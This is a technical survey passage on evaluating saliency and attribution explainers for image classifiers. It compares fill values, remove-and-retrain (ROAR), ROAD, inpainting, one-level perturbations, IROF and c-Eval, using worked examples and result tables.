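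Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy can fall simply because the images are unfamiliar to the network. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified 0.5% of the damaged ones correctly, against 76.68% of the originals. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to classify most of the photographs, so the original network's accuracy was a poor measure of how much information was left.

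Removing pixels damages the image differently for each explainer, which can distort the ranking. Plain gradients scatter their top-ranked pixels over the picture, so deleting them leaves thousands of specks with sharp edges, while Grad-CAM's coarse map produces a few large patches. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues observe that scattered gradient maps outperform the others on such tests most of the time. They advise using the tests only to compare explainers whose maps look alike.

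### How a fill value can reverse a ranking

In a hypothetical photograph, a solid black crow fills half the image and pure white sky fills the other half. The model gives "crow" a probability of 0.90 for the photograph and 0.05 for an all-black or all-white image. Explainer P ranks the crow's pixels first, and Explainer Q ranks the sky's pixels first.

| Explainer and fill value | Start | Half removed | All removed | Deletion AUC |
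|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (crow first), black | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Q (sky first), black | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| P (crow first), white | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Q (sky first), white | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

A black fill doesn't change the black crow, so P's first step has no effect and Q wins. With a white fill, P wins by the same margin. Neither explainer is better, because the model must be recognising the crow by its outline, which depends on the contrast between the two halves.

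An explainer can also score well because its baseline matches the fill value. In the crow example, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline assigns exactly zero to every pixel of the crow, because those pixels equal the baseline. It therefore ranks the sky first, and a deletion curve with a black fill gives that ranking a good score.

Stassin and colleagues tested how much the choice of fill affects the scores of nine explainers and three control maps, using ResNet-50 and 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They tried black, white and two kinds of random fill, and compared the scores using Kendall's τ. For ordinary pixel deletion, which they call Pixel Flipping, τ between some pairs of fills was below 0.2. The twelve maps form 66 pairs, and at a τ of 0.2, switching fills reverses the order of about 26 of them. When they deleted square patches instead of pixels, τ stayed above 0.85, or about five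 reversals at most. Patches probably help because the holes then have the same shape for every explainer.

Stassin and colleagues recommend repeating faithfulness tests with several fill values. Using four values takes four times as many forward passes as using one, but still far less compute than training a network. Repeating the tests shows whether a ranking depends on the fill value, though not which value is right.

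### Putting a limit on the damage

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, describe a trade-off in choosing the radius for blurring removed pixels. A small radius adds almost no artefacts but removes hardly any information, while a very large one turns the image into a nearly constant colour. They required accuracy to drop to zero on completely blurred images and chose a radius of 14 pixels.

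They then estimated how much of the remaining damage comes from artefacts. They removed pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, and measured F and U, the respective areas above the two accuracy curves up to a chosen share of pixels removed. Each area is the sum of an information part and an artefact part. The artefact part of U can't exceed U, so a small U means the artefacts are weak, at least for holes in unimportant places.

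Holes in important places may have a different shape and do more damage. To measure the difference, Brocki and Chung repeated both curves with masks from other, randomly chosen images, shifted by 10 to 100 pixels. A borrowed mask contains no useful information about the picture, so both removal orders should destroy about the same amount of evidence. Any difference between the new areas Fˢ and Uˢ should then come from artefacts. This gives an upper limit on the artefact part of F:

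$$F_A \leq U + F^s - U^s$$

Suppose F is 0.10, U is 0.01, Fˢ is 0.05 and Uˢ is 0.04. Artefacts then account for at most 0.02 of the area, and lost information accounts for 0.08 to 0.10. An explainer whose interval lies entirely below this one is worse, even if artefacts are as strong as they could be.

On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the limits were tight enough to rank four explainers after blurring 20% of the pixels. All four beat a random order, and SmoothGrad came first. At 40%, the model had lost most of its accuracy, and SmoothGrad and its squared variant were too close to rank. Brocki and Chung note that the ranking agrees with human intuition, but this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. The calculation also assumes that a borrowed mask produces artefacts as strong, on average, as the image's own mask.

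### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues took the more expensive route of making the damaged images familiar. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has four steps:

1. Train a network on the original images and use the explainer to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in every image with the mean colour, and make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
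3. Train a new network from scratch on each altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the matching altered test set. Lower accuracy means a better explainer.

The experiments used three datasets: ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images, Food 101, with 75,750 photographs of dishes, and Birdsnap, with 47,386 photographs of birds. They covered 18 estimators and included the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. Training five networks on each of the 540 altered datasets took 2,700 runs.

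The baselines were removing pixels in a random order and removing them in the order given by a Sobel filter, which marks edges without using the model. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random order, on every dataset and at every level. A new network trained without the pixels they ranked highest was more accurate than one trained without randomly chosen pixels. The gap to the random order was widest with 90% of pixels removed, and at that level the best and worst of the three methods were only 3.62 percentage points apart on ImageNet. All three had appeared to work when the model was not retrained.

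With 15 noisy copies per image, SmoothGrad takes about 15 times as much computation as the explainer it starts from, yet it also did worse than random. Two close variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the values before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, but left the reason to future work.

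Few researchers have the compute to run the test at this scale. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compares eight explainers at five levels with three training runs each, 120 in total. That was too many for ImageNet, so the paper reports ROAR results only for the small images of CIFAR-10.

### Why retraining answers a different question

ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the altered images for any network that learns to use it, whereas a deletion curve tests one particular network. For example, the wolf classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues relied on snow. A new network trained on the same images with the snow removed can learn to use the animals' faces instead. If its accuracy stays high, as it may, a map that correctly shows the original classifier's reliance on snow gets a poor ROAR score.

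Hooker and colleagues use an artificial dataset to argue for retraining. It has 16 features, only four of which carry a signal about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The original linear model lost accuracy quickly, as if the ranking were good, while retrained models lost none until informative features were removed. They conclude that retraining detects the bad ranking, which the test without retraining misses.

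Their formula for the data allows another reading, because every feature also contains the same random disturbance, at a different strength. A least-squares model gives weight to the 12 uninformative features because it can use them to estimate the disturbance and subtract it from the other four. The original model lost accuracy partly because it had been using the removed features. Retraining correctly shows that those features carry no signal about the label, but it does not show that the original model relied on them.

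Redundant features create a similar gap. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that if several features carry the same information, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed. They therefore measure accuracy at several removal levels and look for a sudden drop.

The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If an explainer marks exactly the pixels of a bird, replacing them with the mean colour leaves a flat, bird-shaped patch, and a new network can learn to recognise the silhouette. Accuracy then stays high, so the explainer scores badly even though it found the right pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) identified this leakage in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

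ROAR's results also depend on how scattered the removed pixels are. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two uninformative ways of removing pixels from CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. One removes scattered random pixels, and the other removes a random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives accuracy after retraining.

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
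|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.56% | 72.69% | 70.99% | 67.72% | 61.95% |
| One rectangle | 65.86% | 43.84% | 28.15% | 17.05% | 5.33% |

Neither method uses the model, but removing a rectangle looks like a far better explainer than removing isolated pixels, because a rectangle can remove the whole bird, while the content of a single missing pixel can largely be inferred from its neighbours.

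Song and colleagues then applied a small blur to the maps of real explainers. Blurring uses only the map, so by the data processing inequality it can't add information about the model. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels, blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. The gains were often small, and the results were inconclusive for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse. Before blurring, a measure of mask scatter accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between the maps.

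*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same effect on CIFAR-10. Smoothing the maps from the paper's own explainer raised its ROAR result to about Grad-CAM's level. ROAR therefore measures map complexity to some extent, as well as faithfulness. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which remove whole objects, did so well.

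Song and colleagues also use a two-pixel example to show that a map can get a perfect ROAR score without any information about the model. Each pixel is randomly 0 or 1, and the label is the value of the first pixel. If a map always ranks the first pixel higher, removing the top-ranked pixel removes all information about the label, whichever pixel the model relies on.

### Negative values and the sign issue

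Cai, Ardoin and colleagues give another reason for ROAR's poor results, which they call the sign issue, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026). Explainers such as Integrated Gradients give negative values to features that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest values first, so the most negative pixels stay until last. Many of these pixels can lie on the object itself, and a new network can learn to use them.

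For example, suppose a model treats a certain kind of wheel as evidence for both "convertible" and "sports car", but as stronger evidence for "convertible". The wheels may then get a negative value in an explanation of "sports car". After the program removes the rest of the car, the wheels are the best remaining clue that the picture shows a car, so the retrained network does better than it should.

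A feature can raise a class's raw score and still lower its probability. Suppose two classes have raw scores of 2 and 1, so the softmax function gives the first class a probability of 0.73. A feature that adds 0.5 to the first score and 1.5 to the second makes the scores equal, which lowers the first class's probability to 0.50. A correct explanation of that probability gives the feature a negative value, although the feature is evidence for the class. A negative value on the object therefore isn't necessarily an error by the explainer.

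The simplest fix is to rank pixels by absolute value. Squaring each value gives the same order, and Hooker and colleagues had already tried that. Squaring moved their three basic explainers from worse than random to slightly better than random, so the sign issue seems to account for the most surprising part of ROAR's result. It accounts for less of SmoothGrad-Squared's large lead, since squaring alone brought only a small gain.

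Ranking by size doesn't solve the problem of redundant features, so Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels and remove the rest. They then retrain the model on the resulting images and treat higher accuracy as better. This tests whether the explainer found features that influence the model's decision, without requiring it to find every feature that could reveal the label.

They also reduce training by fine-tuning the explained network on altered images, using 20% of the training data, instead of training from scratch. The fastest version, KAFT-C, fine-tunes only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. They report a 100-fold speed-up over full keep-and-retrain with 10% of the data and 10% of the epochs (passes through the data). Freezing the other layers also keeps the test closer to the original model, because the network can't learn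 new features to replace the missing ones.

Cai and colleagues compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and STL10 (somewhat larger photographs). With 90% of the pixels removed, ROAR again ranked all three methods below random. Its ranking also varied, with Integrated Gradients highest on STL10 and lowest on MNIST. Every version that keeps the top-ranked pixels ranked Integrated Gradients first on all three datasets.

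The single score is the area between two curves, both computed by fine-tuning only the model's last layer. One curve keeps the pixels with the highest attribution values, and the other removes the pixels with the largest absolute values. The area is large if the explainer separates useful pixels from useless ones. The experiments also add ImageNet and Smoothed Integrated Gradients, which adds noise to the images along the integration path.

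| Network and dataset | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Smoothed Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, MNIST | 26.01 | 39.48 | 72.48 | Not tested |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | −1.44 | 5.24 | 20.03 | Not tested |
| EfficientNet-B0, STL10 | −0.41 | 0.92 | 21.67 | Not tested |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.84 | 9.58 | 21.50 | 30.07 |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | −5.02 | 14.43 | 3.31 | 30.05 |

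Integrated Gradients does well everywhere except on Swin-T, a vision transformer, where its curves nearly match those of a random order. Cai and colleagues suggest that gradients along the straight path are close to zero for long stretches, or that interacting features cancel out. Noise along the path may reduce this cancellation, which would explain why the smoothed version performs better there.

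These results show that the revised tests rank explainers more consistently than ROAR, but they are weaker evidence that the rankings are accurate. Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to rank highest for theoretical reasons, and they count that result in favour of their tests. They also fill removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which gives it the kind of advantage seen in the crow example. Hooker and colleagues had found that keeping pixels hardly separated the explainers, so the choice of networks and explainers probably matters too.

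Mask shapes can still reveal the class when the program keeps pixels instead of removing them. Higher accuracy is better in this case, so the leak raises the score of an explainer that outlines the object, whereas in ROAR it lowers that score. Fine-tuning only the last layer probably reduces this effect, since the network can't learn new features for recognizing silhouettes.

### Filling holes from their surroundings

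Rong and colleagues tried to avoid retraining by using a better fill. Their test, ROAD (Remove and Debias), fills missing pixels by noisy linear imputation. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each of the four at the corners. If the side neighbours have brightness 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 and all the corners have 0.6, the missing pixel gets 1.8/6 + 2.4/12 = 0.5. When neighbours are missing too, the program solves a system of linear equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise, because a perfectly smooth patch would be easy to recognise.

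The fill has no sharp edges and makes the shape of the mask harder to see. Rong and colleagues report that removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave more consistent rankings of explainers with this fill than with a constant colour. They also report that the test uses up to 99% less computation than ROAR because it needs no retraining.

But the fill can restore a single missing pixel almost exactly, while it can't recover the middle of a large hole from its edge. Deleting the top pixels of a scattered map may therefore remove little information. Song and colleagues found that blurring maps improved ROAD results in 78 of 81 comparisons, about as often as for ROAR. Cai and colleagues also object that many explainers measure importance relative to a chosen baseline, so a test that fills the holes with something else no longer measures what those explainers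 estimate.

Generative inpainting uses a second neural network to fill the removed pixels with plausible content. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) use it in *Inpainting Insights* to improve an explainer rather than an evaluation curve. Their method, LILI, is a version of LIME that hides segments with the inpainting network LaMa instead of a flat colour. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features that a classifier computes for real and altered images, with lower scores being better. LaMa scored 6.7, LIME's flat colours 30.5, and an older inpainting network 56.5. Inpainting therefore does not always bring an image closer to the training data than a flat colour does.

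A realistic fill can also restore the object it was meant to replace. In one photograph, LaMa repainted three rose hips because the mask had left traces of them around its edge. Enlarging masks by a few pixels hid the traces and removed the fruit, but larger masks cover more of the neighbouring segments. A segment's shape can also reveal its content. In a photograph of a sticking plaster, LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important segment with any of eight simple fills, but LILI did.

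LILI's explanations were only slightly better than LIME's on average. Lindl and colleagues cropped each of 100 images to the area the explainer marked, then scored the explanation by combining the crop's size with the model's confidence in it. The mean score, where lower is better, was −1.63 for LIME and −1.82 for the best version of LILI, a small difference compared with the spread between images. LILI's segment rankings were also slightly less stable from run to run.

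Inpainting adds little enough computation to be practical for deletion curves. Lindl and colleagues report about 4.4 seconds per explanation for LIME and 12.1 for LILI without enlarged masks, on one graphics processor. With LIME's usual 1,000 altered images per explanation, inpainting adds about 8 milliseconds per image. At that rate, scoring 8 explainers on 1,000 photographs in 20 steps, which requires 160,000 altered images, would take about 20 minutes longer. But late in the curve, when little of the photograph remains, the inpainting network has to generate most of the picture, and the score may depend on what it generates.

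### Changing pixels by one brightness level

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, avoid holes by changing every pixel as little as possible. Image files usually store brightness in 256 levels, and their test moves each value up or down by one level. It chooses the direction that increases the model's error L, using the fast gradient sign method, a standard way of fooling a classifier:

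$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial X}\right), \qquad \epsilon = \frac{1}{255}$$

Here X is the image and δ is the change. The altered image looks the same to a person, but the model usually misclassifies it. The program then undoes the changes, starting with the pixels that the explainer ranks highest, and records the probability of the correct class. As with an insertion curve, a larger area under the curve is better.

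Nieradzik and colleagues tested the curve on 15 combinations of dataset and network. They used Kendall's τ to compare the rankings of explainers between combinations, and counted how often each step moved the probability in the expected direction.

| Curve | Mean agreement between rankings (τ) | Steps in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, black fill | 0.236 | 64.8% |
| Insertion, black background | 0.353 | 67.1% |
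| Insertion, blurred background | 0.432 | 65.4% |
| One-level changes | 0.466 | 96.7% |

The new curve is much smoother, but its agreement is only slightly higher than that of blurred insertion. Nieradzik and colleagues treat a steady rise as a sign that the images remain in distribution. Yet an ordinary insertion curve can also fall legitimately, because restoring a region that counts against the class should lower the class's probability.

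More seriously, the test favours explainers based on gradients. Undoing the change to one pixel lowers the error by roughly ε times the size of the gradient at that pixel, so the best removal order is close to the ranking that plain gradients give. Averaged over all 15 combinations, SmoothGrad came first and plain gradients second. But on blurred insertion, plain gradients came last among the 14 real explainers.

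The test also has the weakness that Integrated Gradients was designed to correct. Where the model's output has flattened, changing a feature by one level has no effect, even if the model would fail without that feature. The curve measures sensitivity to tiny changes rather than reliance on a region's content. The altered images are also still unusual, even though their pixel values barely change. Nieradzik and colleagues point out that many other one-level changes, such as darkening every pixel, don't change the model's output.

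### Choosing a repair

The repairs differ more in what they measure than in how well they remove the distribution shift. The table lists the compute each one needs on the same benchmark, where an ordinary curve takes 160,000 forward passes.

| Repair | Cost | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four fill values | 640,000 passes | Reveals rankings that depend on the fill | Can't show which fill is right |
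| Limit on artefacts | About 640,000 passes | Gives each score a margin of error | Assumes borrowed masks do equal damage |
| ROAR | 160 training runs, one for each explainer and level | Makes the altered images familiar | Tests new networks |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | About a hundredth of full retraining | Keeps most of the original network | Mask shapes can still leak |
| ROAD | 160,000 passes and a linear system per altered image | Hides edges and mask shapes | Restores isolated pixels too well |
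| Inpainting | 160,000 passes and about 20 minutes of painting | Gives realistic images | May repaint the evidence |
| One-level changes | 160,000 passes and 1,000 backward passes | Leaves no visible holes | Favours gradient explainers |

ROAR and fine-tuning also need explanations for training images. Even 10% of ImageNet's training set requires about 128,000 maps per explainer, and computing them can take longer than the fine-tuning if the explainer is slow.

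When ranking explanations of an existing model, the best use of limited compute is probably to delete patches instead of single pixels and to repeat the curve with a constant colour, a blur and ROAD's fill. These fills distort images in different ways, so a ranking that holds under all three is less likely to be a side effect of any one of them. If the rankings differ, full retraining won't show which is right for the original model. Retraining is more useful for finding out which pixels contain information about the label, where it helps that the new network can use pixels differently from the original.

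## Curves designed to be cheap: IROF and c-Eval

Retraining a network for every explainer takes more compute than many research groups have. IROF and c-Eval avoid retraining by testing explainers on the existing network, and they need no human judges. IROF (iterative removal of features) computes a deletion curve by removing whole segments of an image instead of single pixels. c-Eval holds the features the explainer picked out fixed and measures how much the rest of the image has to change before the network predicts a different class.

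### How IROF works

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, set out to design a test that groups with little computing power could run, especially those working on medical AI in poorer countries. It has five steps:

1. Divide the image into segments. Rieger and Hansen used 300, made by SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour.
2. Average the explainer's importance values within each segment, and sort the segments by this average.
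3. Starting with the most important segment, replace the segments one at a time with the mean colour of the dataset. Record the model's score for the class after each replacement.
4. Divide every score by the score for the unaltered image, so that the curve starts at 1.
5. Take the area over the curve (AOC) and average it over all images.

In symbols:

$$r_{n,l} = \frac{p(x_n^{(l)})}{p(x_n^{(0)})}, \qquad IROF = 1 - \frac{1}{NL}\sum_{n}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{r_{n,l-1}+r_{n,l}}{2}$$

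Here p is the model's score for the class, x_n⁽ˡ⁾ is the n-th image after l replacements, r is the height of the rescaled curve, L is the number of segments and N is the number of images. The double sum divided by NL is the average area under the curve, and subtracting this average from 1 gives the average area over the curve. A higher IROF score is better.

In the earlier four-region example, Explainer 1's deletion curve started at 0.90 and had an area of 0.325. Dividing by 0.90 gives an area of 0.36 under the curve, so the IROF score is 0.64. Explainer 2 gets 0.47. Halving the model's confidence at every step would not change either score, because each curve is divided by its starting value. IROF does not adjust for where the curve ends, so an explainer scores lower if the model keeps some confidence in the class for a blank image, however good the ranking is. The normalized curve can also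 rise above 1 if a removed segment counted against the class.

Segments reduce the number of steps, since an image of 224 by 224 pixels has only 300 segments of about 167 pixels each. They also deal with the similarity between neighbouring pixels. Deleting one pixel from a dog's ear barely changes the score, because the pixels around it still show the ear. Deleting the whole segment removes that information at once.

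Segmentation only reduces the dependence between inputs, although Rieger and Hansen write that it bypasses this dependence. When an image is divided into 300 segments, a large dog covers dozens of them, and the model may recognise the dog from half of those. In the photograph of two goldfish, either fish can still support the prediction after the other is removed.

The averaging in step 2 also affects the ranking of segments. Suppose one segment has 400 pixels with an importance of 0.2 each, and another has 100 pixels with 0.5 each. The larger segment has the higher total (80 against 50), but IROF removes the smaller one first because its average is higher. Using totals would favour large segments for their size. With either totals or averages, the score doesn't reflect how importance varies within a segment, so a speckled gradient map and a smooth one can score the same.

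The method needs an input that divides naturally into parts. Photographs do, but Rieger and Hansen leave text and EEG recordings to future work.

### Comparing explainers with random removal

To check the test itself, Rieger and Hansen asked how reliably it could tell an explainer from a random choice. For each image, they replaced the top 10% of segments according to the explainer, then a random 10%, and compared the two drops in the score. They summarised the differences with a paired t-test:

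$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

where d̄ is the mean difference between the two drops, s_d is the standard deviation of the differences, and n is the number of images. With 40 or 50 images, a t above about 2 is significant at the usual 5% level. They ran the same comparison on single pixels and on the square patches of Samek and colleagues.

| Test | Plain gradients, 40 images | SmoothGrad, 50 images | Grad-CAM, 50 images |
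|---|---|---|---|
| IROF, mean colour | 5.44 | 5.99 | 7.81 |
| IROF, black | 1.58 | 3.97 | 4.73 |
| Square patches | 2.77 | 2.97 | 3.32 |
| Single pixels, mean colour | 2.10 | 5.00 | 3.26 |
| Single pixels, black | 1.92 | 0.55 | −1.75 |

IROF with the mean colour has the highest t in every column. Rieger and Hansen conclude that IROF is the most sensitive of the tests, and the results with this fill value support that. But the fill value matters about as much as the use of segments. For plain gradients, replacing segments with black instead of the mean colour lowers t from 5.44 to 1.58, the lowest value in the column. They state that all five tests reach significance on 40 images, but their table gives p-values of 0.12 for IROF with black and 0.06 for black pixels.

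The paper also reports identical figures for SmoothGrad and plain gradients on 50 images. One of the two tables probably contains a copying error, so the SmoothGrad column may show the results for plain gradients.

The negative value for Grad-CAM means blacking out its top pixels did less harm than blacking out random ones. Scattered black pixels from random removal probably disrupt the model's predictions more than the compact black regions from Grad-CAM do. IROF removes whole segments, which makes the removed regions more alike between Grad-CAM's order and the random order. This may explain much of IROF's advantage.

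A high t means that a test can distinguish a map from random removal with few images, but the map may still contain no information about the model. In IROF's results, the Sobel filter beats random removal by a wide margin even though it never uses the network.

### IROF scores on ImageNet

Rieger and Hansen then computed full IROF curves for five networks, using 100 ImageNet photographs that the networks classified correctly. The table gives the scores multiplied by 100. The rows for guided backpropagation and the averaged map come from their companion paper, *Aggregating Explanation Methods for Neural Networks Stabilizes Explanations* (2019), which reports the same scores for the other maps.

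| Map | VGG19 | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | Inception | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 68.4 | 65.5 | 61.0 | 60.3 | 50.1 |
| Sobel filter | 79.6 | 75.6 | 74.5 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| LIME | 73.4 | 66.7 | 67.6 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Plain gradients | 81.4 | 76.2 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 72.6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 84.3 | 80.9 | 77.6 | 73.7 | 74.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 79.8 | 76.2 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 73.3 |
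| SmoothGrad | 83.9 | 77.5 | 77.7 | 77.9 | 75.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.1 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 78.7 | 73.5 |
| Average of five maps | 86.6 | 80.9 | 81.1 | 79.9 | 76.7 |

Every explainer beats the random order on every network, and all except LIME also beat the Sobel filter everywhere. Some margins over the filter are tiny. On VGG19, Integrated Gradients scores 11.4 points above random, and the Sobel filter scores 11.2 points above random.

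Many of the gaps between explainers are too small to interpret, such as Grad-CAM's lead of 0.1 points over SmoothGrad on ResNet101. According to the caption, all standard errors are below 0.05, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be 5 points in the table. Comparing explainers on the same images makes the error of a difference smaller than that, but not small enough to make a 0.1-point lead meaningful.

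Rieger and Hansen also describe the ranking differently in the two papers. In 2019 they wrote that it varies considerably between networks, but in 2020 they called it relatively constant, with LIME and guided backpropagation as exceptions. Guided backpropagation causes much of the difference, because it ranks last of the six explainers on Inception and first on ResNet50. The rank correlation between those two networks is about 0.97 without it and about 0.1 with it. So how stable the ranking looks depends on which explainers are compared.

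Rieger and Hansen also noticed that less accurate networks tended to have higher scores. They infer a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and suggest using IROF to measure how interpretable a network is. A simpler explanation is that the raw scores partly measure how fragile each network is. VGG19 has the highest score for most explainers, but it also has the highest score for random removal, so its confidence falls quickly whatever is removed. Grad-CAM's lead over random removal is 17.7 points on VGG19 and 23.4 on Xception, which had looked like the least interpretable of the five networks by raw score.

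The 2019 paper introduced IROF mainly to support averaging several explainers. The simplest version of this method scales the maps of five gradient-based explainers to the same total and takes their mean. If a true importance map exists, the squared error of the mean map equals the average squared error of the five maps minus the variance between them. For example, if a pixel's true importance is 5 and two explainers give it 4 and 8, their squared errors are 1 and 9, with an average of 5. The mean value is 6, with a squared error of 1. The mean map's squared error therefore can't exceed the average across the explainers, but it can exceed that of the best one. In the IROF results, the averaged map scored highest on four networks and tied with guided backpropagation on ResNet50.

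### Skin lesions

For a medical test, Rieger and Hansen used photographs from the ISIC skin lesion challenge. They retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained Xception network to distinguish seven skin conditions, including melanoma. The network reached 66.4% accuracy.

SmoothGrad (35.3) and Grad-CAM (35.2) scored highest, followed by guided backpropagation (33.0), the Sobel filter (30.3), Integrated Gradients (29.2), plain gradients (25.7) and LIME (23.2). Random removal scored 19.2. Rieger and Hansen describe the ranking as identical to the one on ImageNet, but LIME scored higher than Grad-CAM there for the same type of network.

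An edge filter outperformed three explainers, which is a warning for anyone who wants to use those explainers to check a diagnostic model. Rieger and Hansen point out that plain gradients are a common choice for this purpose. The explainers may have missed what the network used, but the network may instead have relied on the edges of the lesion, which the filter happens to mark.

All scores are much lower than on ImageNet, and Rieger and Hansen take this as a sign that skin diagnoses are harder to interpret. The random score also fell, from 50.1 to 19.2, so this network seems less sensitive to removal in general. The fill may contribute, because the mean colour of many skin photographs is probably close to skin colour, so painting over healthy skin would change very little. The number of classes also matters. With seven classes, a network with no evidence gives each class an average probability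 of 0.14, compared with 0.001 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### What IROF saves

The IROF paper's comparison of computing time is an estimate. Rieger and Hansen assumed that training a ResNet50 on eight graphics processors takes 29 hours, and ROAR needs 25 training runs per explainer. ROAR would therefore take about 30 days for one explainer and 241 days for the eight maps in their comparison, so they left it out. They did not publish a running time for IROF itself.

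Scoring eight maps on 100 images in 300 steps with IROF takes 240,000 forward passes per network. A single pass through ImageNet's training set involves 1.28 million images, and training makes many such passes. IROF therefore takes several orders of magnitude less computation than ROAR, as Rieger and Hansen claim.

IROF can require more forward passes than an ordinary deletion curve. For 8 explainers and 1,000 images, 300 steps require 2.4 million passes, fifteen times the 160,000 needed for a deletion curve with 20 steps. Removing 15 segments at a time would match that lower number but produce a less detailed curve. Segmentation also adds some work, but each image needs segmenting only once for all explainers.

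### IROF in later work

*Relational Local Explanations* (2022) used IROF to compare explainers of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. The paper's reasons for using IROF were that it is efficient and works on segments, unlike the usual single-pixel curves.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a larger benchmark, suggests that the choice between segments and pixels can greatly change the ranking. In one of its comparisons of 17 explainers, Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ came first and second under IROF but 12th and 13th under pixel deletion. Occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn, also ranked higher under IROF (5th) than under deletion (15th). Score-CAM and Grad-CAM++ produce coarse maps, which lose almost no detail when averaged over segments. IROF also removes the advantage that scattered maps tend to have under pixel deletion. However, the disagreement alone doesn't show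 which ranking is more accurate.

### How c-Eval works

A deletion curve needs a ranking of features, but some explainers return only an unranked set, such as a few highlighted segments. *c-Eval* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test for such sets. If the highlighted features determine the prediction, it should be hard to change the prediction without changing them.

The test freezes the features in the explanation and looks for the smallest change to all the others that makes the model predict another class. For an image x, an explanation e and a change δ, the score is

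$$c(e) = \inf\left\{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \;:\; \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \in e,\;\; \mathrm{label}(x+\delta) \neq \mathrm{label}(x)\right\}$$

The size ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and "inf" is the lower limit of the sizes that change the classifier's prediction. A higher c(e) means a better explanation. If nothing is frozen, c(∅) is the size of the smallest adversarial change, which is a change designed to fool the classifier. If everything is frozen, no change is possible, and Vu and colleagues set the score to infinity.

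Freezing more features can never make the prediction easier to change, so an explainer could raise its score by highlighting most of the image. Vu and colleagues therefore only compare explanations of similar size. They also report the ratio

$$C(e) = \frac{c(e)}{c(\varnothing)}$$

because some images lie closer than others to the boundary between two classes. A ratio of 1 means that freezing the explanation made no difference. A ratio of 2 means that the rest of the image has to change twice as much as it would with nothing frozen.

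### A linear example

Suppose a model has three input features with weights 4, 3 and 0, and the predicted class leads the only other class by 10. Reducing a feature by 1 reduces the lead by that feature's weight. The lead has to fall to zero for the prediction to change.

The smallest change that erases the lead is proportional to the weights. Reducing the first feature by 1.6 and the second by 1.2 lowers the lead by 4 × 1.6 + 3 × 1.2 = 10, and the size of this change is √(1.6² + 1.2²) = 2. In general, the size of the smallest change is the lead divided by the length of the weight vector, here 10/√(4² + 3² + 0²) = 10/5 = 2. A slightly larger change in the same direction changes the label. Freezing a feature removes its weight from the calculation.

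| Frozen feature | Weights left | Smallest change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 3, 0 | 10/5 = 2.00 | 1.00 |
| First | 3, 0 | 10/3 = 3.33 | 1.67 |
| Second | 4, 0 | 10/4 = 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Third | 4, 3 | 10/5 = 2.00 | 1.00 |

An explainer gets the best score for picking the first feature and no credit for picking the third, because the model ignores it.

For a linear model with two classes, the ratio depends only on s, the share of the squared weights that belongs to frozen features:

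$$C = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-s}}$$

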